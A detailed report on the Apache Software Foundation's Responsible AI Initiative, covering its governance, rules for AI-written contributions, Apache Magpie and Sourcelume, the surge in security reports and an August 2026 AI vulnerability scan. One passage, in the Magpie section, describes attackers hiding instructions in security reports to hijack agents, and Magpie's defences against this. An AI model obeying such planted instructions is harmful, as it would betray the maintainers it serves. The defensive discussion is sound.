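The June duties closely followed the promises in the April launch release, so the vice president and committee would have been responsible for delivering what the ASF had advertised to donors. The July duties mainly concern how people at the ASF use AI. Coordinating the management of models could include arranging access to them, but the board no longer required the vice president to provide that access. The board also left out support for AI-related projects and community work. Neither the June nor the July duties mention Anthropic or its donation.

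The board gave no reason for the delays, the new duties or the loss of the committee. It dissolved two other board committees soon afterwards, one for security in August and one for legal affairs in September, but the ASF's list of decisions does not connect these changes with the initiative.

The change of duties seems to have had little effect on the initiative's work. In October, Khudairi (2026) described that work in *What the ASF Responsible AI Initiative Has Built So Far* under almost the same three headings as in April. Volunteers do much of the work in four groups, which cover security, innovation, policy, and education and outreach.

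The ASF's *About* page for the initiative invites anyone to take part, but *Get involved* says that the discussion list is open to ASF members and that people have to ask for an invitation to the chat channel. A Kafka committer who is not an ASF member can suggest changes to the initiative's website but apparently can't join its main discussion. This is more restrictive than the open mailing lists that Apache projects normally use.

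The board's agenda for 19 August included an item to "Allocate Budget for Vice President, Responsible AI". The board probably approved it, because the ASF marks postponed items as tabled and did not mark this one that way. The published list gives no amount.

The initiative's separate budget partly resolves the treasurer's question from the spring about whether to track its spending. The ASF can now charge an AI subscription to the initiative instead of to its own general costs. But this would not necessarily show whose donation paid for the subscription, since Alpha-Omega also funded the initiative.

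### What "responsible" means at the ASF

Genender presented a charter for the initiative to the board in August. Khudairi quoted its two aims in full: to support the open source technologies that AI relies on, and to help Apache communities adopt AI in an open way that fits the ASF's values. The first aim comes from the April launch, and the second is closer to the duties of the July office.

The charter relies on four principles. The ASF's *What we do* gives a short definition of each:

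- **Human oversight:** people remain accountable for what they contribute and release.
- **Licensing integrity:** contributions respect open source licences and provenance, meaning where the material came from.
- **Security:** work done with AI must not weaken the security of a project or the foundation.
- **Documentation:** people record their decisions and practices openly.

These principles are about how people make software. PlusOne's *The ASF Responsible AI Initiative* (2026) similarly defines "responsible" as using AI in line with the foundation's mission of providing software for the public good. It summarizes an ASF podcast with Genender and Andrew Musselman of the Tooling Initiative.

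Elsewhere, "responsible AI" usually refers to how AI systems affect people. On the OECD's AI website, the *Working Group on Responsible AI* describes its goal as AI that is fair and inclusive and respects human rights. All Tech Is Human's *Responsible AI* page mentions audits for bias and research into AI's effects on society.

A bank might use Spark to prepare data for a model that decides who gets a loan. If the model rejects more people from one district than their finances justify, the bank has failed to use AI responsibly in the usual sense. Spark's developers may still have followed the ASF's four principles by reviewing its code, respecting its licences, keeping it secure and documenting their decisions. The ASF also couldn't simply ban this use of Spark, because an open source licence can't exclude particular uses.

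The ASF has stated its principles clearly, but the initiative's name could mislead a donor who expects research on bias or model behaviour. The ASF writes on its sponsor page that "AI is only as responsible as the systems it runs on". This makes some sense for security, since an attacker who can change the data passing through Kafka might be able to corrupt a model trained on it, but much less for fairness, since a perfectly secure system can deliver biased data.

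### What happens when someone submits AI-written code

The ASF's most detailed rules about AI are in the *ASF Generative Tooling Guidance*, which covers code and documentation that people write with AI and contribute to Apache projects. The initiative's charter relies on these rules, but Anthropic's gift did not create them. The ASF's Legal Committee issued the first version before the initiative existed (*ASF Legal Committee Issues Generative AI Guidance to Contributors*), and the current text dates from August 2026.

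The ASF allows AI-written code and does not keep a list of approved tools. It makes contributors responsible for checking the code. Under the ASF's Individual Contributor License Agreement (ICLA), contributors state that their contributions are their original work and that they have the right to license them. AI makes it harder to be sure of this, because a model may reproduce somebody else's code from its training data.

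Suppose a contributor finds that Airflow skips a nightly job when the clocks change. The contributor asks Claude for a fix and gets a new function of 60 lines. Before Airflow accepts it, several things should happen:

1. **The contributor reads the tool's terms.** They must give the contributor ownership of the code, or rights broad enough to contribute it under the Apache licence. If the terms allowed only non-commercial use, the contributor could not submit the function. The terms may also depend on how the contributor used Claude. In a draft, the ASF's *Generative AI Tool Terms*, the first step is therefore to identify the exact plan and means of access.
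2. **The contributor checks for copying.** A scanner might find that 15 of the 60 lines match an open source calendar program. If that program has a compatible licence, the contributor can keep the lines and follow its terms, for example by preserving a copyright notice. Otherwise the contributor should replace them.
3. **The contributor reviews the function.** It might assume that clocks always change by an hour, which is wrong in a few places. The contributor corrects this and makes sure they can explain how the rest works.
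4. **The contributor labels the change.** The ASF recommends adding a line such as "Generated-by: Claude Opus 4.8" to the commit message, the note that programmers store with each change.
5. **An Airflow committer reviews it.** The function has to meet the same standard as code that a person wrote without AI.

If the contributor later learns that some of the function came from a program with an incompatible licence, the ICLA requires them to tell the ASF.

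The check for copying is the weakest step. Scanners can only match code that is already in their databases, so they would probably miss lines from a company's private software. Many AI tools also don't indicate whether their output resembles their training data. The ASF acknowledges that contributors can't always be reasonably certain they have permission to use everything in the output.

A contributor could instead argue that the code would not be copyrightable even if a person had written it. This might work for a single obvious line, but probably not for a 60-line function. The ASF advises contributors not to rely on this argument alone, because the law on AI output is unsettled and may differ between countries.

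It is also unclear how much a person must do before AI-written code becomes their "original creation". The ICLA has a separate procedure for submitting other people's work, but it requires complete details of the source, which the ASF considers impractical for AI output because contributors generally can't find them. The ASF allows code written entirely by AI, yet still requires contributors to call their submissions original.

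In the United States, copyright covers only the parts of a work that a person created. The ASF's *AI-generated code in Apache projects* cites a 2025 appeals court decision, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which held that only humans can be authors. If the contributor carefully rewrote half of the Airflow function, copyright could protect that half. The Apache licence relies on copyright, so its conditions might not bind someone who copied only the other half.

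The initiative has written several pages of practical advice to accompany the legal guidance. The ASF's *Best practices* labels these pages as unofficial drafts, so they don't fulfil Genender's duty to establish policies. The ASF's *FAQ* says projects can adopt whichever recommendations they find useful.

The drafts differ from the legal guidance in small ways. The guidance allows a contributor to name an AI tool after either "Generated-by" or "Co-authored-by", while the ASF's *Policy recommendations* reserves "Co-authored-by" for people. An earlier draft, the ASF's *Commit messages for AI-assisted code*, recommended another label, "Apache-ai", which the current recommendations omit. Software that searches for AI-written code would work badly if projects used different labels. Labelling is also voluntary, so a search could not reliably show how much of Apache's code came from AI.

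### Access to AI models

Khudairi said in-kind donations gave the projects access to AI models and tools. One such donation was access through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which ASF teams used to scan 230 code repositories. This donation was separate from the $1.5 million in cash.

For everyday use, the ASF built LLMAO, a gateway that passes requests to large language models and records who made them. The ASF's *Welcome to Apache LLMAO* explains how to use it. A Kafka committer who wants help with a failing test signs in with an ASF account, creates an access key for Kafka and picks an approved model. The committer then enters the key in a coding tool, which sends its requests through LLMAO.

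Because each key belongs to a person and a project, the ASF can see how much AI each project uses, which would help it share a limited supply. LLMAO also shows who can see the prompts sent to each model, which matters if a prompt includes details of an unfixed vulnerability. According to the ASF, an earlier version of the site said that LLMAO billed calls to the user's project. This probably meant recording costs under the project's name, since volunteers do not normally pay for the ASF's shared services.

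PlusOne also mentions self-hosted models, which the ASF can run on computers it controls so that private prompts don't have to go to an AI company. This requires open-weight models, whose files developers have released for others to run. The podcast's guests discussed a longer-term dream of having an open-weight model under the Apache name.

The ASF's *Tooling* (2026), which collects the Tooling Initiative's reports to the board, has the strongest evidence of what the Responsible AI Initiative's budget pays for. In August, Fisher reported that Tooling had been paying "small charges for tokens and hosted LLMs" and that these costs now belonged to the Responsible AI budget. Fisher also wrote that one Tooling staff member was now working only for the Responsible AI Initiative.

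This makes it likely that donated cash paid for some access to models, but doesn't show how much. Fisher still had to ask the treasurer what Tooling had spent. The budget could also include Alpha-Omega's money, and "hosted LLMs" could mean models that the ASF runs itself or rents from somebody else. The report doesn't specify which budget pays the staff member.

Tooling was already paying for these services, so moving the bills left it with more money for other things but gave no one more access to AI. The staff member's new role probably did more to expand the initiative's work, although it may have left Tooling with less help.

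In October, Khudairi wrote that the initiative was still producing recommendations for how to govern and use donated funds, computing time and tokens. The ASF may already have spent some of the money by then.

### Apache Magpie

Magpie is an Apache project that helps maintainers use AI agents, which are AI systems that can carry out a series of steps. The board tabled the Magpie proposal in May and approved it unanimously on 17 June, at the meeting where the board first tabled the Responsible AI committee. The ASF's June minutes list 22 founding members of Magpie, five of whom were also on the proposed committee. Magpie has its own project management committee, independent of Genender's office.

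According to Apache Magpie's documentation, the project provides "skills", text files that tell an agent how to do a particular job. If someone reported a flaw that made Airflow write passwords to its logs, the agent would check whether anyone had already reported it, suggest how serious it was, and draft a reply and a fix. A maintainer would have to approve the reply before Magpie sent it, and the fix before it became part of Airflow.

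Magpie's developers consider its tools for sorting reports and drafting security fixes stable. Its tools for helping new contributors and for checking one's own code are still experimental. The developers have switched off a mode that would let agents merge minor changes without review. In Apache Magpie's founding proposal, they planned to keep it off until the other modes had run for two quarters and there was evidence that contributors were happier with the project. They ruled out ever merging security fixes automatically.

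These approvals put the ASF's principle of human oversight into practice, though a tired maintainer could still approve a fix without reading it properly.

An attacker could also hide instructions in a security report, hoping the agent will follow them. Magpie tells agents to treat text from outsiders as information, never as instructions. It also runs the agents in a restricted environment where they can't read the maintainer's passwords. This restriction is important because models don't always follow their instructions.

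Magpie is meant to work with models from different companies and with models that maintainers run themselves. Its founders called it unsustainable and unfair that maintainers need either an expensive subscription or free access from an AI company. They hoped that the ASF would eventually run a model that maintainers could use without "accepting a vendor's gift".

This is a reasonable criticism of the initiative's approach, which relies on such gifts for much of its access to AI. But Magpie reduces the risk. If Anthropic stopped providing free access to Claude, Airflow's maintainers could keep their Magpie workflows and switch to another model, though the new model might not work as well.

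There is no direct evidence that Anthropic's cash paid for Magpie. The founding proposal calls Magpie the "operational layer" for the initiative's goals, and Khudairi lists it among the groups that support the charter. The ASF's launch announcement, *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Project* (2026), does not mention the donation. Airflow's maintainers were already using an early version of Magpie when the founders wrote their proposal, and the ASF does not normally pay people to develop its projects. The initiative could more easily pay for the AI models that Magpie uses.

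### Apache Sourcelume

Sourcelume helps people record where AI training data came from and how others may use it. The board established it as a project on 19 August. It builds on existing standards for describing datasets by adding digital signatures and a way to publish the signed descriptions, according to the ASF's *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects* (2026).

With Sourcelume, a company that publishes a million photographs could sign a statement that it had permission from every photographer. An AI developer who later downloaded the photographs could check that the company made the statement and that nobody had changed it since.

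The company could have lied about the permissions and still produced a valid signature. Jamie Goodyear, who chairs the project, said that signing provides accountability and is not an endorsement. If the photographers complained, the developer could at least show what the company had promised.

Sourcelume is the work listed in October that comes closest to responsible AI in the usual sense, because it deals with the data that shapes a model. But a dataset can be biased even if the record of its origins is complete and accurate.

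The ASF's announcement of Sourcelume does not mention Anthropic's donation or any other funding from the initiative. Khudairi's title refers to what the initiative "has built", which seems too strong for Sourcelume and Magpie because both have their own project management committees and the ASF has not shown that the initiative paid to develop either one.

### Events

The April plans also included events. The ASF's main conference, Community Over Code, took place in Glasgow in October. It had 168 sessions over four days, according to the ASF's *Community Over Code Glasgow 2026 Recap* (2026). Several speakers discussed how contributors can trust each other and reach agreement when AI agents write the code. Genender and Musselman recorded their podcast there.

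These activities fit the initiative's plans, but the ASF doesn't say in its reports on the conference that Anthropic's money paid for any of it, and the ASF already held the conference every year before the gift. A scholarship for someone who couldn't otherwise have attended would be better evidence that the initiative made a difference, but the ASF has not reported awarding one with the initiative's money.

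## The rise in security reports that the money was meant to help with

Anthropic gave the money partly because it expected open source maintainers to face many more security reports. The increase had already begun at the ASF, which received 98 reports in December 2025 and 386 in March 2026, the month before the announcement. It received 739 in May.

### How a report becomes a CVE

Apache projects normally work in public, but they handle security reports privately, because an attacker who learned of a flaw early could use it before there was a fix. The process, based on the ASF's *Reporting security issues in ASF code* and its instructions for committers, has six main steps:

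1. **Arrival.** Someone emails the ASF's central security team or the project's own security list.
2. **First check.** The central team discards messages that are obviously invalid and forwards the rest to the project. It can't be an expert on every project, so it forwards a report if in doubt, according to the ASF's *ASF Security Resources*.
3. **Investigation.** The project team works out whether the flaw is real. If it rejects the report, it writes to the reporter to explain why.
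4. **CVE number.** If the team accepts the report, it asks for a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, the standard identifier for a published flaw. Only the ASF's security team can assign these numbers to Apache projects.
5. **Fix.** The team adds a fix to the project's public code without mentioning security. The ASF suggests combining it with a general clean-up so that its purpose is harder to guess.
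6. **Release and announcement.** The team publishes a new version, announces the flaw and credits the person who reported it.

Someone could still work out what a fix is for, so the team has to release it soon after adding it to the public code.

This process can take months even when it goes well. On 2 March 2026, Pavel Kohout of the security company Aisle reported a flaw in the HTTP Server's code for consulting user directories. The program could keep using memory after freeing it, which attackers can sometimes exploit. According to a notice archived by Openwall (2026), the project fixed the flaw on 3 June and released the new version on 8 June, 14 weeks after the report.

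The investigation can be the hardest part to plan for. Suppose someone reports that a certain request crashes Kafka. A maintainer has to set up the right version and send the request. If Kafka crashes, the maintainer still has to decide whether an attacker could send that request. If only an administrator could, the crash may not count as a vulnerability, since administrators can shut Kafka down anyway. A written security model, which sets out whom the project trusts, makes such decisions quicker.

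Minor flaws take time too, because the ASF's policy is to publish a CVE for every vulnerability in released code, however low its severity. The ASF handles this work in email threads and acknowledges that it is easy to lose track of which threads still need attention.

### What the monthly counts show

The ASF's *Security Team* (2026) collects the team's reports to the board and has counts up to May. The open issues in the table are those the team was tracking at the start of the following month.

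| Month | Reports received | Open issues | Median age of open issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 98 | 297 | 105 days |
| January 2026 | 160 | 359 | 79 days |
| February 2026 | 200 | 440 | 64 days |
| March 2026 | 386 | 629 | 47 days |
| April 2026 | 515 | 856 | 44 days |
| May 2026 | 739 | 1,139 | 51 days |

December's count was typical. An older copy of the ASF's *Security Team* page lists between 66 and 119 reports received in each of the previous five months, and 79 in March 2025. The count for May was therefore at least six times that of any month in the second half of 2025.

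From January to May, the ASF received exactly 2,000 reports, while the number of open issues grew by 842. This suggests that the projects and the security team closed about 1,160 issues by rejecting them, publishing fixes or merging duplicates. By the same calculation, they closed about 100 issues in January and 450 in May. These are rough estimates, since the ASF doesn't publish the number of closed issues and one report may describe several flaws. But they suggest that the projects and the security team closed over four times as many issues in May as in January and were still falling behind.

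The median age of open issues fell by more than half between December and April. This doesn't necessarily mean that old issues were being resolved, because a large number of new reports lowers the median even if the old ones stay open. The median rose again in May despite a record number of new reports, which suggests that many reports from the previous two months were still open.

At the end of April, according to the ASF's annual report, 651 issues were waiting for a project to decide whether they were real, and another 230 were confirmed and waiting for a fix or a release. About three quarters of the backlog was therefore still waiting to be assessed, which is the work the Log4j team wanted to pay its members to do.

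The central team also handles email that has nothing to do with vulnerabilities. It received more than 41,000 messages in the year to April, or about 114 a day. After it removed spam and grouped the remaining messages, it had 2,788 conversations, of which 1,862 were vulnerability reports. Another 456 came from people confused to find the Apache licence on a device, often because Android uses it.

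The number of reports varies a lot between projects. In May the HTTP Server received 47, Airflow 46 and Iceberg, which manages large data tables, 44. Kafka received 13 and Spark 10. A project can struggle with far fewer. Thrift, which helps programs in different languages exchange data, doesn't appear in the counts for November to February, yet the security team noted throughout the winter that Thrift's PMC seemed to lack the time to assess reports promptly. AI can't be the only cause of the ASF's backlog if some projects were short of people before the surge reached them.

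### How many of the reports are real

The monthly counts show how many reports the ASF had to handle, but not how many were valid. Comparing the 336 CVE records that the ASF published in the year to April with the 1,862 reports it received would give a misleading estimate, because many of those reports were still open and some of the CVEs came from reports made the year before. The ASF wrote in its annual report that it would take some months to know how many of the AI-assisted reports described real vulnerabilities.

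Some of the reports clearly identified real vulnerabilities. Cyber Daily (2026) reported a 170 percent increase in Apache's published vulnerabilities for the year to mid-May. The number of reports grew faster, but this doesn't prove that the reports got worse, because Apache publishes vulnerabilities weeks or months after receiving the reports.

The counts also can't show how many reports AI produced. The ASF security team's *huntr.com discontinued* said that most reports were now "LLM-assisted in some way". This could mean that a model found the flaw, or that a person found it and asked a model to improve the English.

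In a draft of its May report to the board, Apache HTTP Server (2026) described an "extraordinary surge" in security reports since February, driven by AI analysis. Most of the reports were still valid, although the project was probably rejecting a somewhat higher share than before. Most of the flaws AI found were of low or moderate severity. The version released on 4 May fixed 11 vulnerabilities, probably a record for the project, which rated one as important, two as moderate and eight as low.

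The project nevertheless could not keep up with its growing backlog, and without a ticketing system it was likely to miss reports. Only a few of its 126 committers answered security email, assessed reports and reviewed fixes. The project had not added a committer since November 2022, though one person had just accepted an invitation.

In a GitHub post, *Addressing AI-slop in security reports*, ppkarwasz (2026) wrote that Log4j's bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding flaws, had received 32 reports through the YesWeHack platform between July 2024 and November 2025. Only three led to a published vulnerability. The programme then received 50 reports in three months. ppkarwasz compared this to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone overwhelms a server with requests, and explained that public work on Log4j had slowed because its maintainers were busy with reports.

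Bounties may explain part of the difference between the two projects. If a report takes almost no effort to produce and might earn a reward, it can be worth sending even when it is probably wrong. A few volunteers still have to read the reports, whether most of them are right or wrong. The HTTP Server's maintainers couldn't solve their problem with a better filter, because most of the reports they received were worth reading.

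### How the ASF responded

The ASF has no bug bounty, but outside companies have offered bounties for flaws in some of its projects. In April it decided to stop accepting reports through one of them, Huntr. The security team said that the volume had "exploded" and the quality had "imploded", and that Huntr lacked a good way to manage reports automatically. The team told Huntr about this and got no answer. People can still send reports directly to the ASF, without a reward.

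Huntr has since announced that it is moving from bounties for open source software to competitions in attacking AI systems, so the ASF might have lost this source of reports anyway. Leaving Huntr didn't reverse the rise in reports, since the ASF received 224 more in May than in April.

The part-time contractor who joined the security team on 1 March was Piotr Karwasz, then chair of the Log4j team. The security team told the board in June that he had been a great help, but that the load still left it little time for anything else. It had also made several changes to how it works:

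- It opened an early version of a dashboard where each PMC can see its unresolved reports, so that fewer get lost in email.
- It took the first steps towards having AI agents help with the initial assessment of reports.
- It began asking people who send large batches to pick a few of the most severe and convincing reports. The team checks these first, then decides what to do with the rest.

The team made the last change because new reporters were sending batches that seemed to be mostly invalid. If someone sends 40 reports and the best five are wrong, the team has good reason not to spend a week on the other 35. The risk is that one of the 35 is real and the reporter or AI tool ranked it too low. In May the team was holding back 33 reports in this way.

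It isn't clear whether Anthropic's money paid for any of this. The security team told the board in March that it was already including the higher volume of reports in its budget plans for the following year, so the ASF would probably have increased its spending on the problem even without the gift.

### Do AI companies create the burden they pay for?

One objection to Anthropic's gift is that the company sells AI models that find flaws, which volunteers then have to deal with. On this view, the $1.5 million is closer to partial compensation than to charity.

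The HTTP Server's report offers some support for this. It attributed the growing backlog partly to "bulk analysis" that the project had received through Alpha-Omega, which Anthropic helps to fund. Alpha-Omega also used a Mythos model to scan two unnamed ASF projects, according to the ASF's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026). The ASF's security team found the results specific and well reasoned. But even good reports take time to check, so an organisation funding the ASF's security work was also adding to that work.

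Anthropic's own figures suggest that models can find flaws faster than people can fix them. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reported that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open source projects. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of these disclosures, and Anthropic knew of fixes for 629 of the vulnerabilities, about 12 percent of the total.

Anthropic attributes the gap to the long time it takes to create patches, which makes fixes lag behind reports. The HTTP Server flaw that took 14 weeks fits this explanation. Anthropic's notes on how it counts include other possible reasons. Maintainers may decide not to fix a real bug because it is in code that attackers can't normally reach. Some findings may also be wrong, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an independent check.

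For the rest, Anthropic first paid outside security firms to reproduce each flaw and write a report. The models had produced almost 38,000 candidates altogether. The firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94 percent as real, including flaws someone else had already reported and flaws a maintainer might never fix. Anthropic said human review was the main limit on how many flaws it could disclose, and that it had not yet reported many of the confirmed ones because it lacked the capacity.

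Anthropic pays for the checks, and because of them maintainers receive far fewer reports than the models could generate. When Anthropic skips the checks, maintainers have to do them. Some maintainers ask for unchecked findings, perhaps because they would rather see everything early, but the dashboard doesn't show how many of the 3,225 were sent on request.

Showing that Anthropic caused the ASF's surge is much harder. The number of reports had nearly quadrupled before the company announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Earlier Claude models could have produced some of those reports, but so could other companies' models, and the ASF doesn't publish counts by model. None of the CVE records Anthropic had published on its dashboard was for an Apache project, but this is weak evidence against a link. Anthropic keeps a project's name secret until the disclosure period ends, and the dashboard doesn't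 cover flaws that its customers find and report themselves.

If each report took two hours to assess, a year of reports at May's rate would take about 17,700 hours. At the illustrative $75 an hour used earlier, that would cost about $1.3 million, not including any fixes. The gift would cover about a year of assessment if the ASF could spend all of it that way, but its practice on paying volunteers makes that difficult.

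The main reply to the objection is that the flaws already existed, and attackers with similar models will find them whether or not Anthropic looks. There is some evidence that different people now find the same flaws. Willy Tarreau helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day, and that most were now correct. He also wrote that every day two people, possibly using different tools, reported the same bug, which had never happened before. If two researchers can find a flaw independently, an attacker can probably find it too.

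AI-assisted research can find important flaws. Researchers using AI discovered a vulnerability in Apache ActiveMQ, which passes messages between applications, and the US government later added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The ASF doesn't say whether attackers first exploited it before or after it became public.

So far, though, that catalogue has shown little sign of the predicted wave of attacks. In July 2026, major organisations published about five times as many severe vulnerabilities as in the highest month before Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI (2026). Yet Carrier Management (2026) reported that month that the catalogue showed no rise in exploited flaws during the year. Perhaps defenders were fixing the important flaws in time, or attackers were adopting the models more slowly than many people had feared. The catalogue also can't include attacks that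 nobody has noticed.

Carrier Management noted that Google itself found 401 of the 433 vulnerabilities reported in its Chrome browser in July. Google can pay its own engineers to fix what its models find, but the HTTP Server relies on the few committers who do its security work. A report doesn't protect users until those committers have fixed the flaw and the users have installed the new version.

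The reply is therefore a good reason to look for serious flaws, but it doesn't justify sending volunteers more reports than they can use. It is also weaker for the minor flaws that made up most of the HTTP Server's AI reports, since attackers have less to gain from them. AI companies have indeed made more work for maintainers. But if Anthropic had stopped looking for flaws in Apache software, other people would still have sent reports, and the ASF would have had less help with them. The ASF expected the problem to get worse whatever it did, and concluded that if AI-generated findings were going to arrive anyway, it should run the scans itself, together with the projects.

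## The August 2026 scan of 230 code repositories

Over three days in August 2026, the ASF used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to scan 230 of its code repositories for vulnerabilities. The scan is probably the Responsible AI Initiative's largest single project so far. The ASF said a donation from Anthropic made it possible, but Anthropic had given both cash and access to its models, and it is not obvious which of these the scan depended on.

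Nearly all the public information about the scan comes from a report that the ASF published on 3 September, while it was still sending projects their results.

### The trial scans

The ASF became interested after Alpha-Omega's Mythos scans of two Apache projects. According to the ASF's report, the results changed the question from whether to use such scans to how to use them well.

One of the two may have been Apache HTTP Server, because its May report mentioned bulk analysis from Alpha-Omega. Solr, a search program, is a less likely candidate. Alpha-Omega was testing an AI tool there too, but the ASF's *Apache Tooling Agents* describes that tool as analysing flaws that already have CVE numbers.

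By May the ASF had joined Project Glasswing. On 30 May juan pablo (2026), who works on the wiki program JSPWiki, told a colleague that the security team had asked every PMC a couple of weeks earlier which projects wanted a Mythos scan. JSPWiki applied, and its first task was to provide a threat model.

75 PMCs signed up, a little over a third of the total. Signing up meant extra work, so the projects with the fewest active volunteers may have been the least able to accept, even though they could have the most unnoticed flaws.

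### What a threat model does

The written security model that helps maintainers judge reports is also called a threat model. It covers whom the project trusts, what the project promises to protect, and what it leaves to the people who run the software. It can be very simple, according to the ASF's guidance for projects.

Suppose a museum uses an open source program to show photographs on its website. The program's three-line threat model treats visitors as untrusted, administrators as trusted, and the museum as responsible for securing its own database. An AI model then finds three possible problems.

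| Finding | Under the threat model | What the project does |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator can delete every photograph | Expected, because the program trusts administrators | Closes the report |
| The museum's database has a weak password | The museum's responsibility | Closes the report |
| A visitor can delete a photograph | A real vulnerability | Fixes the program |

The AI can use the threat model to leave out the two that are not flaws in the program. Otherwise, it might report all three as serious, and a volunteer would have to explain why those two are not flaws.

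However, a mistake in the threat model can hide a real flaw. If the museum let school groups manage their own albums as administrators, the program should not trust every administrator with every photograph. An AI model that followed the three lines above would ignore the risk that one school could delete another's pictures.

### Who wrote the threat models

The ASF said that each of the 75 PMCs produced a description of its own security, though many had a lot of help. The security team used AI instructions contributed by Alpha-Omega to draft threat models for PMCs to correct and approve. juan pablo said AI gave the project a head start.

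One of these drafts, which the security team dated 2 June, was for Unomi, a program that collects data about a website's visitors. About 16 of its claims came from the project's documentation or published security notices, and about 30 were inferences that nobody had confirmed. None had yet come from a maintainer. Two of the inferences would rule out whole groups of findings: that Unomi trusts the administrators who write its rules, and that its operators must secure the database behind it. The draft included a question for the PMC about each inference.

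Copilot (2026), an AI tool that reviews code on GitHub, found that the draft referred to an old version of Unomi and to a folder that did not exist. These errors were minor, but they show that the person or model that wrote the draft did not know the current code well. A similar error about which parties Unomi trusts would matter much more.

The security team reviewed every threat model before the scan and checked that it matched the code. The team had drafted some of the models itself, so the PMC's approval was the more independent check. The ASF did not say how many inferences PMCs had confirmed by August.

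Apache Magpie (2026) later used a stricter method. Under its November threat model, which follows Alpha-Omega's template, maintainers may not close a report based on an inference. They also tested the draft on about 40 past issues, code changes and alerts, without telling whoever applied it how each case had ended. They had to narrow three claims because applying them meant dismissing problems that Magpie had fixed. The ASF did not mention a similar test for the threat models it used in August.

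Threat models can also temporarily exclude a known problem. Jarek Potiuk of the security team, writing as potiuk, drafted a threat model for APISIX, which manages traffic between applications, that excluded the project's dashboard until a separate fix was in place. This prevents repeated reports of a problem the project is already fixing, but the exclusion has to end when the fix arrives.

Potiuk described the document as a reference for judging any incoming report, and the AI scan as an additional use for it. The ASF asks people who report a flaw to explain which of the project's security guarantees it breaks, and the security team relies on the same documents when it first checks a report. The preparation may therefore help projects handle the growing number of outside reports, even if they never have another Mythos scan.

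### How the scan ran

The scan itself was simple compared with the preparation, which took about three months from the invitation in May:

1. The teams gave Mythos 5 a project's code and used its threat model as the starting point.
2. They ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at the same time. If one repository took six hours, 230 would take almost two months one after another, but only three days if 20 ran at once.
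3. Project Glasswing's harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work, ran each session. The ASF did not modify it and added only a series of simple prompts.
4. The scan produced a draft patch for each critical vulnerability, and someone or something reviewed it separately. The ASF did not say whether the reviewer was a person or another AI model.

The ASF had its full set of results after two batches and needed few adjustments to reach the quality it wanted. This suggests that other large foundations could repeat the scan without much engineering work, though they would still need access to the model and would have to persuade their projects to write threat models.

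### How projects received the findings

Sensitive findings went first to the affected project's private or security mailing list. The project's PMC then decided what each finding meant for its code and when to fix it, as it would with any other report. Neither Anthropic nor the ASF's scanning team could make changes to a project solely on the basis of Mythos's output.

The scanning team ordered each project's findings by practical urgency instead of relying only on severity ratings. For example, a moderate flaw affecting a login page that everyone uses should come before a severe flaw in a feature that nobody has switched on. The ASF reasoned that a severe flaw in unreachable code isn't what "a volunteer should spend a Saturday on". This is sensible, although the scanning team can't know how every organisation has set up the software, and a feature that is rare overall may be essential to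 a few users.

A draft patch saves maintainers some of the repair work, but they still need to understand the flaw, test the patch, and publish a new version. The Apache HTTP Server project wrote in May that its process for handling fixes took significant effort for every report, and it was trying out AI agents to help.

In May, Anthropic described an industry convention of making vulnerabilities public 90 days after their discovery. Under that convention, flaws found in August would become public in November. The ASF did not mention a deadline for the scan and said PMCs would work to their own timelines. This is easier on volunteers, but it could leave users exposed for longer if a project has nobody available to fix the flaws.

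### The ASF's own audit pipeline

The ASF's Tooling team had already been scanning code with a separate, automated AI audit since early 2026. The audit ran on Gofannon, a platform for AI agents that the team adapted from an AI Alliance project. The team built the audit to check its own release platform, then realised that other Apache projects could use it.

The audit compares code with a published list of security requirements, the Application Security Verification Standard. Suppose one requirement is that a website must limit repeated failed logins. The pipeline divides the work between three AI models:

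- A light model goes through thousands of files and picks out those that might be relevant.
- A medium model makes an inventory of what they contain, such as each login page and its settings.
- A heavy model works out whether each login page really enforces the limit.

The pipeline reserves the most expensive model for the part that needs careful reasoning. The team can change the model at any level without rebuilding the pipeline. One combination uses Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Another uses Mythos for the hardest work and Gemma and Qwen, which the ASF can host itself, for the two lighter levels. Swapping models this way reduces the ASF's dependence on a single supplier, though both combinations still rely on Anthropic for the heavy analysis.

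The Tooling team learned from the pipeline that AI models need information about a project's design and coding standards, and sometimes private details of how people run it. Without this context, the models produced many more false positives and some completely wrong conclusions. The threat models for the August scan provided the same kind of context.

The ASF ran the pipeline and the Glasswing scan on the same repositories to compare their strengths, and used what it learned to tune the Glasswing scans. It must have tuned the prompts or the threat models, since it left the harness unmodified. The ASF did not publish the comparison, which could have been the most useful part of the report for other foundations because it would have shown how much they could achieve without Mythos.

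The pipeline was also less finished than the September report might suggest. A June copy of *Apache Tooling Agents* states that nothing in the team's repository was ready for production use. Three months later, the team was still only planning a service that projects could run for themselves.

### How good the results were

The ASF gave one measured result, that computing for a scan with a reviewed threat model cost about one-fifth less than for a scan without one. It attributed the saving to the AI spending less effort rediscovering decisions that the project had already documented.

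This is plausible, but the ASF did not describe how it made the comparison. Scanning the same repositories with and without a threat model would be a fair test. Comparing different repositories would be less reliable, because those without threat models might have been larger. The figure also seems to leave out the time spent preparing the threat models. If each one took a PMC and the security team ten hours in total, the 75 models would have taken 750 hours.

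The 75 PMCs signed up with "more than 180" repositories, but the ASF scanned 230. Some PMCs may have added repositories later, or the ASF may have scanned about 50 others, possibly to see what a scan cost without a threat model. Khudairi wrote in October that the scans covered 75 PMCs and 230 repositories, which favours the first explanation. If the second is correct, the scan was less closely tied to projects' requests and threat models than the ASF's description implies.

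The ASF also reported low levels of false positives but gave no number. Most PMCs can't have finished checking their findings by 3 September, so this judgement probably came mainly from the scanning team. The team acknowledged that some findings had got through even though a threat model covered them, and it planned extra reviews to catch these. The false positive rate depends on whether such findings are counted. If 100 findings included five mistakes and another ten that were accurate but outside the threat model, the rate could be 5 or 15 percent.

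A low rate would fit Anthropic's experience, since the outside firms it hired confirmed 94 percent of the findings they had reviewed by November. But those firms reviewed findings from many projects and did not test the ASF's scan.

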